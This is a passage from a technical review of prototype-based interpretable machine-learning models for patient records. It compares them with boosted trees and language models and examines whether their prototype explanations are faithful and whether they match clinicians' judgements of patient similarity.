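MEDIC is the only one of these models whose developers compared it with standard methods for tables of patient data. Karolczak and Stefanowski scored each model by the geometric mean of its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A single decision tree is easy to read, while random forests and XGBoost combine many trees, which makes them accurate but hard to read.

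| Dataset | Patients | MEDIC | XGBoost | Random forest | Single tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cirrhosis | 312 | 0.689 | 0.684 | 0.674 | 0.656 |
| Kidney disease | 158 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.737 | 0.745 | 0.743 | 0.733 |

MEDIC has the best score for cirrhosis, ties for first on kidney disease and comes fourth of five on diabetes, where an ordinary neural network also beats it. Karolczak and Stefanowski don't report how much the scores vary, and with so few patients a lead of 0.005 means little. They tuned each model over 100 trials to maximise the cross-validated score they report and don't describe a separate test set, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high. The kidney dataset is too easy to show which methods are better.

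The comparison with the single tree matters most for readability, because a doctor can follow a small tree without knowing anything about embeddings. MEDIC beats the tree by 0.004 on diabetes and by 0.033 on cirrhosis, but the cirrhosis inputs include follow-up time, which would not be available for a new patient.

Cai, Yu and van Aken and their colleagues compared their models only with other neural networks, so their results don't show whether Rudin is right to prefer simple models for structured data. Three studies from 2026 show how strong a fairly simple baseline can be on MIMIC-IV. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, Shin and Kim's *GLoC-EHR*, and *One Loss to Rule Them All* each compare boosted trees, such as XGBoost, with foundation models. A foundation model first learns general patterns from a large collection of records or text, and developers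 then adapt it to each task. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Study | Death: boosted trees | Death: best model | Readmission: boosted trees | Readmission: best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* | 0.868 | 0.932 | 0.742 | 0.775 |
| Shin and Kim | 0.953 | 0.961 | 0.776 | 0.808 |
| *One Loss to Rule Them All* | 0.882 | 0.963 | 0.726 | 0.744 |

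For predicting readmission, boosted trees come within about 0.03 of the best model in every study. For predicting death, the gap ranges from 0.008 to 0.081. Shin and Kim's trees use simple counts of the codes from the first 24 hours of the stay and come very close to the best network.

ProtoEHR's AUROCs for these outcomes, 0.892 and 0.709, are lower than most of the figures in the table, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. None of the three studies includes a prototype model. ProtoEHR's AUROC for readmission is only 0.003 higher than that of the best models it was compared with, so adding boosted trees could easily change the ranking. A fair test should also include logistic regression or a point score, which are readable, unlike boosted trees.

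### Language models

Cai and colleagues also asked two Llama 3 models to predict death directly, and both predicted it far too often. Those models date from 2024, but small or older language models still do badly when given a list of coded events without task-specific training. In the 2026 tests, Mistral-7B had AUROCs between 0.528 and 0.627 on four tasks. In Shin and Kim's study, Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.827 for death but 0.527 for readmission, which is close to chance, and asking it to reason step by step made it worse. Neither study tested the strongest models of 2026, so these results are weak evidence of what those models could do.

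The best model in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics* is tEHR, a version of Mistral-7B trained further on patient records written out in words. It beat XGBoost and a foundation model trained on 2.57 million patients on all four tasks. When the developers replaced the written descriptions with bare codes, the AUROC for death in intensive care fell from 0.887 to 0.772. The descriptions supply the meaning of the codes, as ProtoEHR's graph does. tEHR takes about 0.3 seconds per patient, which is over a thousand times as long as XGBoost but still fast enough for a ward.

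Language models also do much better with doctors' notes. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, gave Qwen3-8B the discharge summaries of patients with 11 types of cancer and asked whether each patient would die within 90 days. Without task-specific training, the model achieved an average AUROC of 0.858. A logistic regression on word frequencies, trained on 264 to 1,733 patients for each cancer, did about as well. ProtoPatient has not yet been compared with a simple baseline of this kind.

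Zhan and colleagues then tested whether similar patients help by placing five earlier patients' summaries and outcomes before the new patient's summary. The most similar patients lowered the AUROC by 0.034 and random ones by 0.043, a difference within the equivalence margin set in advance. A better search method reduced the drop to 0.019. These results show that similar cases do not automatically improve predictions. They do not carry over directly to prototype networks, which learn their comparisons during training, because this model was not trained to use the cases.

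The same experiment shows how the choice of metric can make examples look useful. With a fixed cut-off of 50%, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.8% when the model saw similar patients, although it ranked patients less well. The examples reduced the model's tendency to predict too many deaths. Moving the cut-off without showing examples raised accuracy more, to 86.5%. Studies of prototypes that report only accuracy could be misleading in the same way.

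### Other hospitals and calibration

ProtoEHR's two datasets come from the same Boston hospital, and models often do worse on data from other hospitals. When Shin and Kim applied their models to EHRSHOT, a dataset from another health system, the average AUROC over three tasks fell by about 0.1. Thukral and colleagues moved their MIMIC-IV models to the eICU hospitals and retrained only the final layer. The retrained models reached AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.59 for predicting return to intensive care, not much better than guessing.

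ProtoPatient has the most encouraging result. Van Aken and colleagues tested it, without retraining, on 1,118 admission notes from a different collection, where its AUROC was 0.874, compared with 0.821 for PubMedBERT. The test covered only five common conditions, such as diabetes and obesity, so it could not show whether ProtoPatient's advantage on rare diagnoses would also hold in a different collection.

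None of the studies of ProtoEHR, PPN, ProtoPatient or MEDIC reports calibration, so doctors have no evidence that the predicted percentages match what happens to patients. Good calibration is possible on these data, since tEHR's predicted readmission risks differed from the observed rates by about half a percentage point on average. But a model can lose it at a new hospital. On EHRSHOT, Shin and Kim's model predicted an average 57% chance of staying longer than a week, but only 31% of patients stayed that long.

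## Do the prototypes shown account for the prediction?

In ProSeNet and MEDIC, the prototypes account for everything the model calculates after the embedding. In PPN, the prototypes and the patient's own test results both contribute to the prediction. Anyone with the trained ProtoEHR model could calculate how much each prototype added to its final score, but the published explanations use a different number. ProtoPatient shows the doctor a patient who only approximates the prototype behind the score. For most of these models, nobody has published tests of how much these gaps matter.

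### Where the prototypes enter the calculation

| Use of the prototypes | Models | What a doctor needs besides the similarities |
|---|---|---|
| The only evidence for the score | ProSeNet, MEDIC, ProtoPatient | The fixed numbers in the last step |
| Weights on the patient's own test results | PPN | The test results and the model's weights for them |
| Extra information mixed into an embedding | GRASP, PRISM, the code, visit and patient adjustments in ProtoEHR | The rest of the embedding and all the later layers |

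When a model bases its prediction only on prototypes, a complete explanation fits on a few lines. Ming and Qu give one for the restaurant review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow", which ProSeNet classified as negative. The two most similar stored reviews have similarities of 0.69 and 0.30, and their weights towards "negative" are 2.1 and 1.1. Multiplying each similarity by its weight gives contributions of 1.45 and 0.33.

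MEDIC's design allows the same calculation, but its published example leaves out the weights, so a reader can't tell whether a prototype raised or lowered the predicted risk of death. Karolczak and Stefanowski list the five prototypes most similar to a cirrhosis patient whose death the model predicted, with similarities from 0.798 to 0.864, and describe findings in those prototypes as contributing to the prediction. One of these findings is the absence of an enlarged liver, although this patient's liver was enlarged.

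PPN's score also splits exactly into parts, but in two ways. Each part is the patient's similarity to a prototype, multiplied by a fixed weight linking that prototype to a test and by a number the model derives from the patient's results on that test. The invented example below has two prototypes, two tests and a constant of zero.

| | Prototype A | Prototype B | Total for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
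| Albumin | 1.20 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| Blood pressure | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.70 |
| Total for the prototype | 0.80 | −0.15 | 0.65 |

The column totals show that resemblance to A raised the risk, and the row totals show that albumin did. Both are correct because the model multiplies the two. The row totals are closer to what the developers intended, since Yu and colleagues use the similarities only to reweight the patient's own information, and PPN was less accurate when it predicted from the similarities alone. A display of prototype patients and similarities gives neither set of totals.

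### What each prototype adds in ProtoEHR

ProtoEHR's prototypes first adjust embeddings that then pass through later layers, so no simple sum gives the effect of these adjustments on the prediction. The last step is much easier to take apart, because the final layer receives only a weighted mixture of stored prototypes. For a single outcome, such as death, the formulas that Cai and colleagues publish reduce to

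score = constant + Σₜ Σⱼ βₜ aₜⱼ rₜⱼ

Here βₜ is the weight of level t (code, visit or patient), and aₜⱼ is the patient's attention weight for prototype j at that level. The last factor, rₜⱼ, is the prototype's value for the outcome, computed by multiplying the stored prototype by the learned weights Vₜ and then by the final layer's weights. A sigmoid turns the score into a risk. For length of stay, each prototype has ten values, one for each class.

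The stored prototypes and learned weights are fixed after training, so each prototype has the same value for every patient, and the product βₜaₜⱼrₜⱼ is its exact contribution to the score. Cai and colleagues report the β values and the attention weights, but not the prototypes' values or contributions.

Attention can be a poor guide to contribution. Suppose a model has only one level, with three prototypes and a constant of zero:

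| Prototype | Attention | Value | Contribution | Score if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.10 | 0.58 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.36 | |

Prototype A has three times as much attention weight as prototype B, but B contributes almost seven times as much to the score. A doctor who saw only the attention weights would focus on A instead of B.

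The last column shows what happens to the score if the program deletes a prototype and shares its attention among the others in proportion to their existing weights. Deleting A doubles the score, even though A's contribution was small and positive. The attention weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the prototypes' values, and A pulls that average down towards its own value of 0.1. High attention therefore means that a prototype pulls the score towards its value, but a doctor needs to know that value to tell whether the prototype raises or lowers the score.

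The contributions also depend on an arbitrary zero point. If the developers added 1 to every prototype's value and subtracted 1 from the constant, every patient's prediction would stay the same. But A would now contribute 0.66, B 0.60 and C 0.10, so A would come first. Developers could avoid this ambiguity by measuring each value from a stated reference, such as the average patient's score. The effect of deleting a prototype does not depend on the zero point.

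Even with a fixed reference, the sum would not explain why B has an attention weight of 0.2 for this patient. That weight depends on the patient's embedding, which the graph, the Transformer and three rounds of prototype adjustments have already shaped. ProtoEHR also doesn't tie its prototypes to real cases, so a doctor might learn that B added 0.40 to the score without learning what B represents.

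### Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Researchers have debated for years whether attention weights show what drives a model's predictions, mostly in models without prototypes. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that the weights may not. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) describes how to apply their tests to models that read clinical notes. One test compares attention weights with gradients, which measure how much a small change to each input would change the output.

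Another test is to look for different attention weights that give the same prediction. In the three-prototype example, weights of 0 for A, 0.344 for B and 0.656 for C also give a score of 0.36. A doctor shown those weights would think that C mattered most and A didn't matter at all.

One reply is that the model never computed those alternative weights for this patient. The weights it did compute were part of the calculation, so it is more useful to test what happens when the most attended items are missing. *Can Attention Be Used to Explain EHR-Based Mortality Prediction Tasks* (2023) did this for predictions of death after haemorrhagic stroke (bleeding in the brain). Removing the features with the most attention lowered the model's AUROC by 0.36. Removing the features that SHAP ranked highest lowered a second network's AUROC by less. This supports using attention as an explanation, but the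 two rankings came from different networks, and the second may cope better with missing data.

A recent study of a time-series model, *CVTA* (2026), also defends attention. It describes setting the attention on three variables to zero, rescaling the rest and measuring the change in prediction error. Masking the three least attended variables made almost no difference, which the paper counts as evidence that the weights are faithful. But some of this result follows from arithmetic. Removing an item with weight a from a weighted average changes the average by

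a / (1 − a) × (average − the item's value)

If a is 0.01, the change is about a hundredth of the difference in brackets. Masking items with very little attention will rarely change much, whatever the model has learned.

The survey *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021) advises against treating an item's attention weight as its contribution to a medical prediction. One problem, which also applies to ProtoPatient's highlighted words, is that an item's embedding may carry information from other items.

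In its last step, ProtoEHR multiplies attention by two other factors. Its developers could report all three, so there is little need to decide whether attention alone explains the prediction.

### The patient that ProtoPatient shows

ProtoPatient computes its score from a learned prototype but shows the doctor the training note nearest to that prototype, so the score can differ considerably from one computed from the displayed note. The choice of note doesn't depend on the new patient, so the doctor sees the same typical case for everyone with suspected pneumonia.

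The display can also suggest a more detailed comparison than the model makes. In an example from van Aken and colleagues, a pedestrian has a head injury after a collision with a bicycle. The output lists phrases from his note, including "struck by a bicycle" and "coma score 9", beside phrases from an earlier patient's note, including "struck by vehicle" and "with a gcs of 10" (GCS is the Glasgow Coma Scale). The model measured only one distance, from the new note's embedding to the prototype. The phrases are the words with high attention in each note. The reader matches them to each other, though a doctor might assume that the model did.

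### What the masking test measured

Van Aken and colleagues did test the faithfulness of the highlighted words. They hid the top-ranked highlighted words in steps of 10%, up to 100%, and measured the AUROC at each step. If the highlights are faithful, the AUROC should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve of AUROC against words hidden indicates more faithful highlights. Because the test takes a lot of computing, they ran it for only three diagnoses: sepsis, bleeding in the brain and pneumonia.

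They compared ProtoPatient's attention with four post hoc methods:

- LIME
- occlusion, which hides parts of the input and watches the output
- two methods based on gradients

ProtoPatient had the smallest area for all three diagnoses. Van Aken and colleagues conclude that its highlights are more faithful than post hoc explanations because the model bases its decisions directly on the highlighted words.

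The comparison has a serious weakness because the post hoc methods were applied to PubMedBERT and not to ProtoPatient, so the curves differ in both the explanation and the model. If ProtoPatient relies on five words in a note and PubMedBERT relies on fifty, hiding a tenth of the words could hurt ProtoPatient much more, even if both sets of highlights were perfectly faithful. Running LIME and the other methods on ProtoPatient would separate the two effects. Hiding random words from both models would also help, by showing how much each model's performance drops when any words are missing.

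The result is still useful evidence that the highlighted words affect ProtoPatient's predictions, and knowing which words do so can reveal a problem. For sepsis, the most attended words include "hypotension", "fever" and "lactate", but also "sepsis" and "septic", so the model may sometimes be repeating a diagnosis that a doctor has already written in the note.

The test does not evaluate the prototype patients, because it hides words in the new patient's note and does not use the prototype patient's note. If a fault in the program made it show a random patient's note each time, the test results would be the same.

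### Removing a prototype

Three tests would show whether a model's prototypes account for its predictions: removing a prototype, replacing it with the case on display, and retraining the model. Such tests are rare even in medical imaging, where only four of the 101 papers that Le and colleagues analysed closely include a test of whether their explanations are faithful.

A removal test deletes a prototype from the trained model and measures how much the prediction changes. In ProSeNet the result is known in advance, because the score falls by exactly the prototype's contribution. The test is more informative for PPN, GRASP and ProtoEHR, whose predictions also use patient information that bypasses the prototypes. Cai and colleagues removed ProtoEHR's prototypes only one whole level at a time and did not examine the effect on individual patients.

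Removing one prototype at a time can understate the effect of redundant prototypes. Suppose prototype B in the earlier example were two identical prototypes, each with an attention weight of 0.1. Deleting one would lower the score from 0.36 to 0.18, and deleting both would lower it to −0.05. *Beyond Patches* (2025), a study of image models, addresses this by removing the most active concepts cumulatively and recording the drop in the model's confidence after each removal.

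Ming and Qu removed a ProSeNet prototype as unimportant if its largest weight was less than a tenth of the largest weight in the model. This left 23 of 30 prototypes in a model for heart tracings. The rule is reasonable for ProSeNet because a similarity can't exceed 1, so a prototype can't contribute more than its weight. Dropping ProtoEHR's prototypes for low attention would be riskier, since a prototype with little attention can have a large value.

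*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) reports that removing 10 of the 21 prototypes from a ProtoPNet model for skin cancer substantially reduced its accuracy. The researchers then generated 25 new prototypes and discarded 9 that focused mainly on the image background. The final model had 27 prototypes and was as accurate as the original.

The original model had therefore relied on at least some of the unwanted prototypes, but other prototypes could replace them. Explanations from the two models would show different images, and both could be faithful, because each explanation describes the model it came from.

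### Swapping in the case on display

A swap test replaces the prototype with the embedding of the case shown to the doctor, then recalculates the predictions. In ProSeNet, PPN and MEDIC, the predictions would not change, because training has already replaced each prototype with the embedding of a real case. For ProtoPatient, the test would measure how much the difference between the prototype and the case shown affects the predictions. It requires no retraining, only a second set of distances for the test patients, but van Aken and colleagues do not report doing it.

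*From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) proposes a related check for models that use a decoder to display their prototypes. The check runs the displayed prototype back through the encoder and classifier to see what the model predicts for it. If a model displayed a patient as a typical death but predicted that the same patient would survive, the display would be misleading.

Ming and Qu ran something close to a swap test when they shortened ProSeNet's prototypes to their key events. The average prototype shrank from 20.1 to 15.1 words for restaurant reviews and from 274.5 to 130.7 amino acids for proteins, with no significant change in accuracy. However, individual predictions can change even when accuracy stays the same, and a doctor needs to know about individual predictions.

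### Retraining the model

Training usually starts from random numbers, which a setting called the seed determines. The same model trained with another seed may learn different prototypes. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) list this inconsistency between runs among the open problems in *This looks like what?*, a review of 53 papers on models that compare parts of an input with prototypes, mostly for images.

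ProtoPool is an image model whose classes share prototypes. According to *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023), its developers found negligible differences between runs in how the classes shared them. This is reassuring, but the prototypes themselves could still show different things from one run to the next.

Attention weights can also change with the random seed used in training. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found this, with especially large differences for a diabetes task based on MIMIC records. Gradient-based explanations varied in much the same way, so replacing attention with gradients would not solve the problem. *SEAT* (2022) also found ordinary attention unstable across seeds and proposed a more stable version.

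No comparable result exists for prototypes in the health-record models. Van Aken and colleagues trained ProtoPatient with three seeds but compared only the accuracy of the three runs. Cai and colleagues did not retrain ProtoEHR for their bootstrap.

Some studies compare runs by measuring the distance between their prototypes in latent space, but this can be misleading because each run learns its own axes. If a second run produced the same latent space turned by 90 degrees, a prototype at (1, 0) would move to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41, even though all distances between patients and prototypes, and every prediction, would stay the same. A better approach would be to compare the exemplars, or to check whether the same patients end up close to the same prototype.

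A faithful explanation can still change from one training run to the next. Suppose two versions of PPN, trained with different random seeds, both give the invented 67-year-old woman a 75% risk, but one matches her mainly to a patient who had septicaemia and the other to a patient who had kidney failure. Each match may correctly reflect how that version calculated her risk, but her doctor would have no good reason to treat either as a fact about her illness, because the match depends on the seed.

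## Does the model's idea of a similar patient match a clinician's?

Comparing a patient with a prototype helps a doctor only if she can see how the two are alike. Training doesn't ensure this, because it shapes the model's measure of similarity in whatever way improves the predictions. An explanation can therefore describe the model's calculation accurately and still present a match that she would reject. Most of the evidence for this problem comes from images, because anyone can judge whether two pictures look alike.

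### Tricking an image model

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested ProtoPNet, the bird-recognising network. They argue that people can interpret its explanations only if image patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to a person, and vice versa. Their two experiments show that each half of this condition can fail.

In the first, they took photographs that the network classified correctly. In one, the network had matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in the photograph. A program then changed the pixels in small areas of the photograph, each by at most 8 levels on a scale of 255, to make the prototype match a different place. People could not see the change, but the network now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had given the head. It still predicted the right species,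 so a user who checked only the prediction would not have noticed the problem.

Someone has to craft that kind of noise on purpose, but the second experiment used ordinary JPEG compression, which leaves faint marks on a picture. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 bird species. When they gave the trained network an uncompressed photograph of one of those species, its similarity to the best-matching prototype was much lower than for the compressed version, though the two looked almost identical. Accuracy fell as well. The network had learned to use the compression marks as a clue to the species, but its explanations showed only matching parts of birds.

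Health records could contain similar clues. Suppose two hospitals pool their records, and only one of them routinely enters a code for long-term aspirin use. If that hospital also treats sicker patients, a network could learn to treat the code as a sign of high risk and place patients who have it close together. A doctor comparing two of these patients' charts would see nothing important in the code. This is only an analogy, since Hoffmann and colleagues worked with bird photographs, but they were more worried about medical images because people may not notice a wrong match between scans as easily as one between birds. Training on altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate.

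Elhadri and colleagues, who reviewed papers published up to 2025, conclude that no one has yet made computed similarity match human similarity. A similarity score does not show whether two image patches match in colour, shape or texture. Some newer models partly address this. ProtoConcepts shows several patches for each prototype, but users still have to guess what the patches have in common. LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture, but leaves shape and texture unexplained.

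Another proposal is to have a vision-language model describe each match in words, but the description would be produced after the fact and might not reflect what the network compared. Elhadri and colleagues suggest a more faithful check, in which one property of the image, such as the colour, is changed to see whether the image still matches the prototype. This would be easy to do with health records, because a program could delete one code or change one blood result and then recalculate the patient's similarity to the prototype. But their review mostly covers image models, so it offers little evidence on which remedies work for records.

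### Checking MEDIC's sample patient

MEDIC's prototypes are short lists of findings, which allows a direct check on medical data. Karolczak and Stefanowski publish the test results of their sample cirrhosis patient, but not how many conditions the patient meets in each of the five most similar prototypes. The counts below come from comparing the values in their tables.

The second-ranked prototype has a similarity of 0.846, but the patient meets only one of its four conditions:

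| Condition in the prototype | The patient | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No enlarged liver | Enlarged liver | No |
| No spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin | None | Yes |
| Cholesterol of at least 667 | 370 | No |
| Copper of at least 103.76 | 42 | No |

The other four prototypes fit somewhat better:

| Rank | Similarity | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 4 of 7 |
| 2 | 0.846 | 1 of 4 |
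| 3 | 0.834 | 3 of 6 |
| 4 | 0.824 | 4 of 9 |
| 5 | 0.798 | 4 of 8 |

The first prototype's upper limit for ALP, a liver enzyme, is printed as 366, but the paper's table of ranges gives 3668. The count for this prototype uses 3668, on the assumption that 366 is a misprint. If 366 were correct, the patient's level of 728 would be above the limit and the count would be three of seven.

The top five prototypes all require a liver of normal size. Three of the model's other nine prototypes fit the patient better than any of these five. The patient meets two of the three conditions in one of them and three of the five conditions in each of the other two. One of those two includes an enlarged liver as a condition.

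A doctor would probably first notice the patient's ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, and albumin of 2.27, far below the clinical lower limit of 3.5. Neither finding appears in any of the 14 prototypes. Karolczak and Stefanowski cite raised triglycerides in the similar prototypes as a sign of the model's nuanced reasoning, but this patient's triglycerides are in the lowest of the three ranges.

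MEDIC's use of embeddings allows such mismatches. Values that narrowly miss the same range can't explain them, since by this stage the model receives only the range each value falls in. Karolczak and Stefanowski give no similarities for the other nine prototypes or for a typical patient, so it is also hard to tell whether 0.846 is high. One patient can't show how common such mismatches are, but they chose this one to illustrate how the model reaches a prediction. Repeating the count for all 312 patients would show how common the mismatches are.

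### When people rate the matches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*, measured the gap for six image models. They used photographs of birds, cars, cats and dogs, and recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In one test, raters judged whether a prototype highlighted a relevant, identifying part of its subject. In another, they judged whether the prototype showed the same thing as the part of the new picture it was matched to.

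| Model | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% |

Raters accepted most of the prototypes but fewer than half of the matches between prototypes and new patients for every model. A hospital that had doctors approve all of a model's prototypes in advance would therefore also need to check whether doctors agree that new patients resemble the prototypes they are matched to.

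With a single prototype for each of seven kinds of animal, TesNet classified about 88% of the pictures correctly, even though its prototypes looked very unlike the parts of the pictures they matched. Accurate classification only requires a similarity measure that separates the classes, so the matches don't have to be convincing.

People could also follow the model's calculation without agreeing that the prototypes resembled the picture. In a third test, Davoodi and colleagues showed raters ProtoPNet's ten most active prototypes for a picture, with their relative strengths and class numbers. Raters guessed the model's answer correctly 96% of the time, but the test used only pictures for which those ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the answer.

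Song and colleagues adapted this method to heart tracings (ECGs). They compared two prototype models on 20 tracings, five for each of four diagnoses: a heart attack in the front wall of the heart, left bundle branch block, right bundle branch block, and extra beats from the ventricles. Seven final-year students from one American medical school rated the explanations without knowing which model had produced them. They judged whether each prototype was a good example of the diagnosis and whether it was a convincing match for the new tracing.

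| | ProtoSSL | SupProto Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Good example of the diagnosis | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| Convincing match | 82.9% | 67.9% |
| AUROC on the full test set | 0.881 | 0.900 |

SupProto Direct, the more accurate but lower-rated model, learns its prototypes from tracings labelled with diagnoses. ProtoSSL first learns recurring patterns from unlabelled tracings, then assigns them to diagnoses. Song and colleagues suggest that training on diagnoses favours the patterns that best separate one diagnosis from another, even if they appear in less typical cases. In one of their heart attack examples, both models' prototypes showed the characteristic change, but it was clearer in ProtoSSL's.

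The difference was consistent across students. The p-value for both questions was 0.0156, the lowest that this test can give with seven raters, so every student must have rated ProtoSSL higher overall on both. They agreed less about individual tracings, with a kappa of 0.29. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

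A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the students answered "yes" about 77% of the time, two of them would agree on about 65% of answers by chance. A kappa of 0.29 therefore means they agreed on about 75% of answers.

The study probably shows both models at their best, because Song and colleagues chose only tracings that had one dominant abnormality and that both models had diagnosed correctly. A doctor most needs to spot a poor match when the model is wrong. Tracings are also easier to compare than health records. The students looked at the shape of the signal within one second, while two patients' records may each contain a hundred codes spread over several years.

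### How far clinicians agree with each other

Few studies have asked clinicians to use structured records to judge how similar patients are, and the two largest described here did not test prototype networks. There is also no agreed standard to test against. In *Recommendations for patient similarity classes*, Seligson, Warner and colleagues report on a 2019 workshop held to define patient similarity and write that universally accepted definitions "remain elusive".

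*Evaluation of data processing pipelines on real-world electronic health records data* (Pikoula, Kallis and colleagues, 2023) used the records of about 30,000 British patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. It described each patient by 16 characteristics, such as age, lung function, smoking and other illnesses. Four methods condensed these characteristics into shorter lists of numbers, and each then proposed the closest match for each of 125 patients. Two respiratory consultants ranked the four proposals for each patient without knowing which method had produced each one.

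The consultants agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Kappa was between 0.13 and 0.24 for the full rankings, depending on the method, and between 0.20 and 0.34 for the simpler question of whether a method had produced the best match. The abstract calls this agreement "moderate", but these values are slight to fair on the scale that Pikoula and colleagues use. The task was hard because all four proposals were meant to be close matches.

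Of the four methods, the one most like the encoder in a prototype network was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each patient's data into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct the original. The patients it placed together nearly always had the same history of allergy and heart disease, but they differed in lung function about 69% as much as patients in general, which is strange for a grouping of people with a lung disease.

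The autoencoder did best on two automatic measures. Its neighbours had the most in common on average across all the characteristics, and its patients formed the clearest clusters. But the consultants ranked its match first in only 39% of ratings, compared with 56% for a method that weighted numerical and categorical data more equally. ProtoEHR's silhouette scores also measure clustering, so they too may not reflect which patients clinicians consider similar.

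Doctors agreed much more in a study of 169,434 patients in Singapore with diabetes, high blood pressure or abnormal blood fats. In *Using Domain Knowledge and Data-Driven Insights for Patient Similarity Analytics*, Oei, Fang and colleagues (2021) had two physicians label 2,240 pairs of patients as similar or dissimilar. The physicians disagreed on 395 pairs, or 18%, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.65. They disagreed on 4% of pairs with diabetes and high blood pressure, but on 26% of pairs with all three conditions.

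Oei and colleagues also tested their own similarity measure, D3K. For each of 80 patients, they mixed D3K's ten most similar patients with ten random ones and asked two physicians to pick the ten most similar. The physicians' kappa with each other was 0.66, which means that about eight of the ten patients each physician chose were also on the other's list. Their kappas with D3K were 0.72 and 0.86, so each physician agreed more with D3K than with the other physician. However, telling close matches from random patients is a fairly easy test.

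These results suggest that doctors broadly agree on who is clearly similar and who is not, but often disagree about which of several plausible patients is the best match. A prototype network has to make this harder choice if several of its prototypes are plausible. Disagreement among doctors limits how closely any model can match all of their judgements, so a study that compares a model with only one clinician is hard to interpret. *Construction of Cohorts of Similar Patients From Automatic Extraction of Medical Concepts* describes earlier work of this kind, in which an expert reviewed the 50 patients that a program had rated most similar from clinical notes. Average precision, which is high when relevant patients come near the top of the list, ranged from 0.55 to 0.91 across six groups of symptoms.

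Some disagreement may arise because similarity depends on the purpose of the comparison. A cardiologist might compare the invented 67-year-old woman with other people recovering from heart attacks, while an infection specialist might look for patients with septicaemia, and both would be right. Researchers running a rating study should therefore tell clinicians what the comparison is for, such as predicting death within 30 days.

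Doctors may also compare patients in steps, which a single distance cannot easily reproduce. *Similarity measures and attribute selection for case-based reasoning*, a study of heart valve replacement, describes clinical decisions as hierarchical and builds its similarity measure from a clinical decision tree. For example, a doctor might first judge whether a patient could survive open surgery, then compare valve details only with patients who had the same answer. An ordinary distance adds up all the differences at once, so agreement on many minor details can outweigh a difference a doctor would consider decisive.

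### Whether the model should agree with clinicians

A learned similarity may be valuable because it could reveal patterns that clinicians miss. For example, two patients who share few codes might both be in the early stages of the same decline. Pikoula and colleagues consider a similar argument, that experts' preconceptions should be kept out of exploratory research. They reply that every method of processing data has its own biases, which researchers rarely measure and have no reason to prefer to clinicians' biases.

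Researchers can test an unfamiliar similarity by checking whether the matched patients also share something the model never saw, such as a later blood result or their response to a drug. They can also repeat the check at another hospital, where a clue like the JPEG marks would probably fail. Even a real new pattern would make a poor explanation at the bedside, because the doctor could not confirm the resemblance by reading the two charts. She would have to trust the model's judgement, which the comparison was meant to make unnecessary.

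Projection offers limited help because it does not change how the encoder places patients. Hoffmann and colleagues could still make ProtoPNet, which uses projection, match a head to a stomach. Readable features help more because they let a user find mismatches. If MEDIC displayed which conditions a patient meets beside each similarity, a doctor would see at once that the second-ranked prototype fits badly. MEDIC could also rank prototypes by the share of conditions met, though its predictions would still depend on the embeddings.

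D3K builds clinical knowledge into the distance itself. It sorts blood pressure and laboratory results into ranges taken from treatment guidelines and numbers the ranges from 1 upwards. If a patient is in range b of B for some variable, and w is the variable's weight, then

score = w × b / B

The similarity of two patients is the sum of the lower of their two scores on each variable, divided by the average of their total scores. Suppose systolic blood pressure is the only variable, with a weight of 1 and five ranges. Readings of 125, 150 and 175 fall in ranges 1, 3 and 4, so their scores are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. The patient at 150 has a similarity of 0.86 to the patient at 175 but only 0.50 to the patient at 125, even though both differ from her by 25 points. Oei and colleagues wanted this result because the patients at 150 and 175 have high blood pressure and the patient at 125 does not.

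Experts can also correct a model's prototypes. Elhadri and colleagues describe two systems for doing this. In ProtoPDebug, users flag misleading prototypes and the model learns to avoid them. The other system learns from people's ratings which prototypes to keep or retrain. Both need prototypes that clearly show one thing, since people can't judge ambiguous ones reliably. Such corrections can lower accuracy when the model's useful features don't match human intuition.

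Editing prototypes does not by itself correct the distances, so it may be more effective to have clinicians judge whether pairs of patients are similar and train the distance on their answers. D3K learns its weights this way, moving pairs that the physicians called similar closer together and dissimilar pairs further apart. Developers of a prototype network could add a training penalty with the same effect, but they would have to decide how to handle pairs on which clinicians disagree. Oei and colleagues discarded all 395 pairs on which their physicians disagreed, so those pairs had no effect on D3K's weights.

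## What can be inferred from a prototype patient's outcome?

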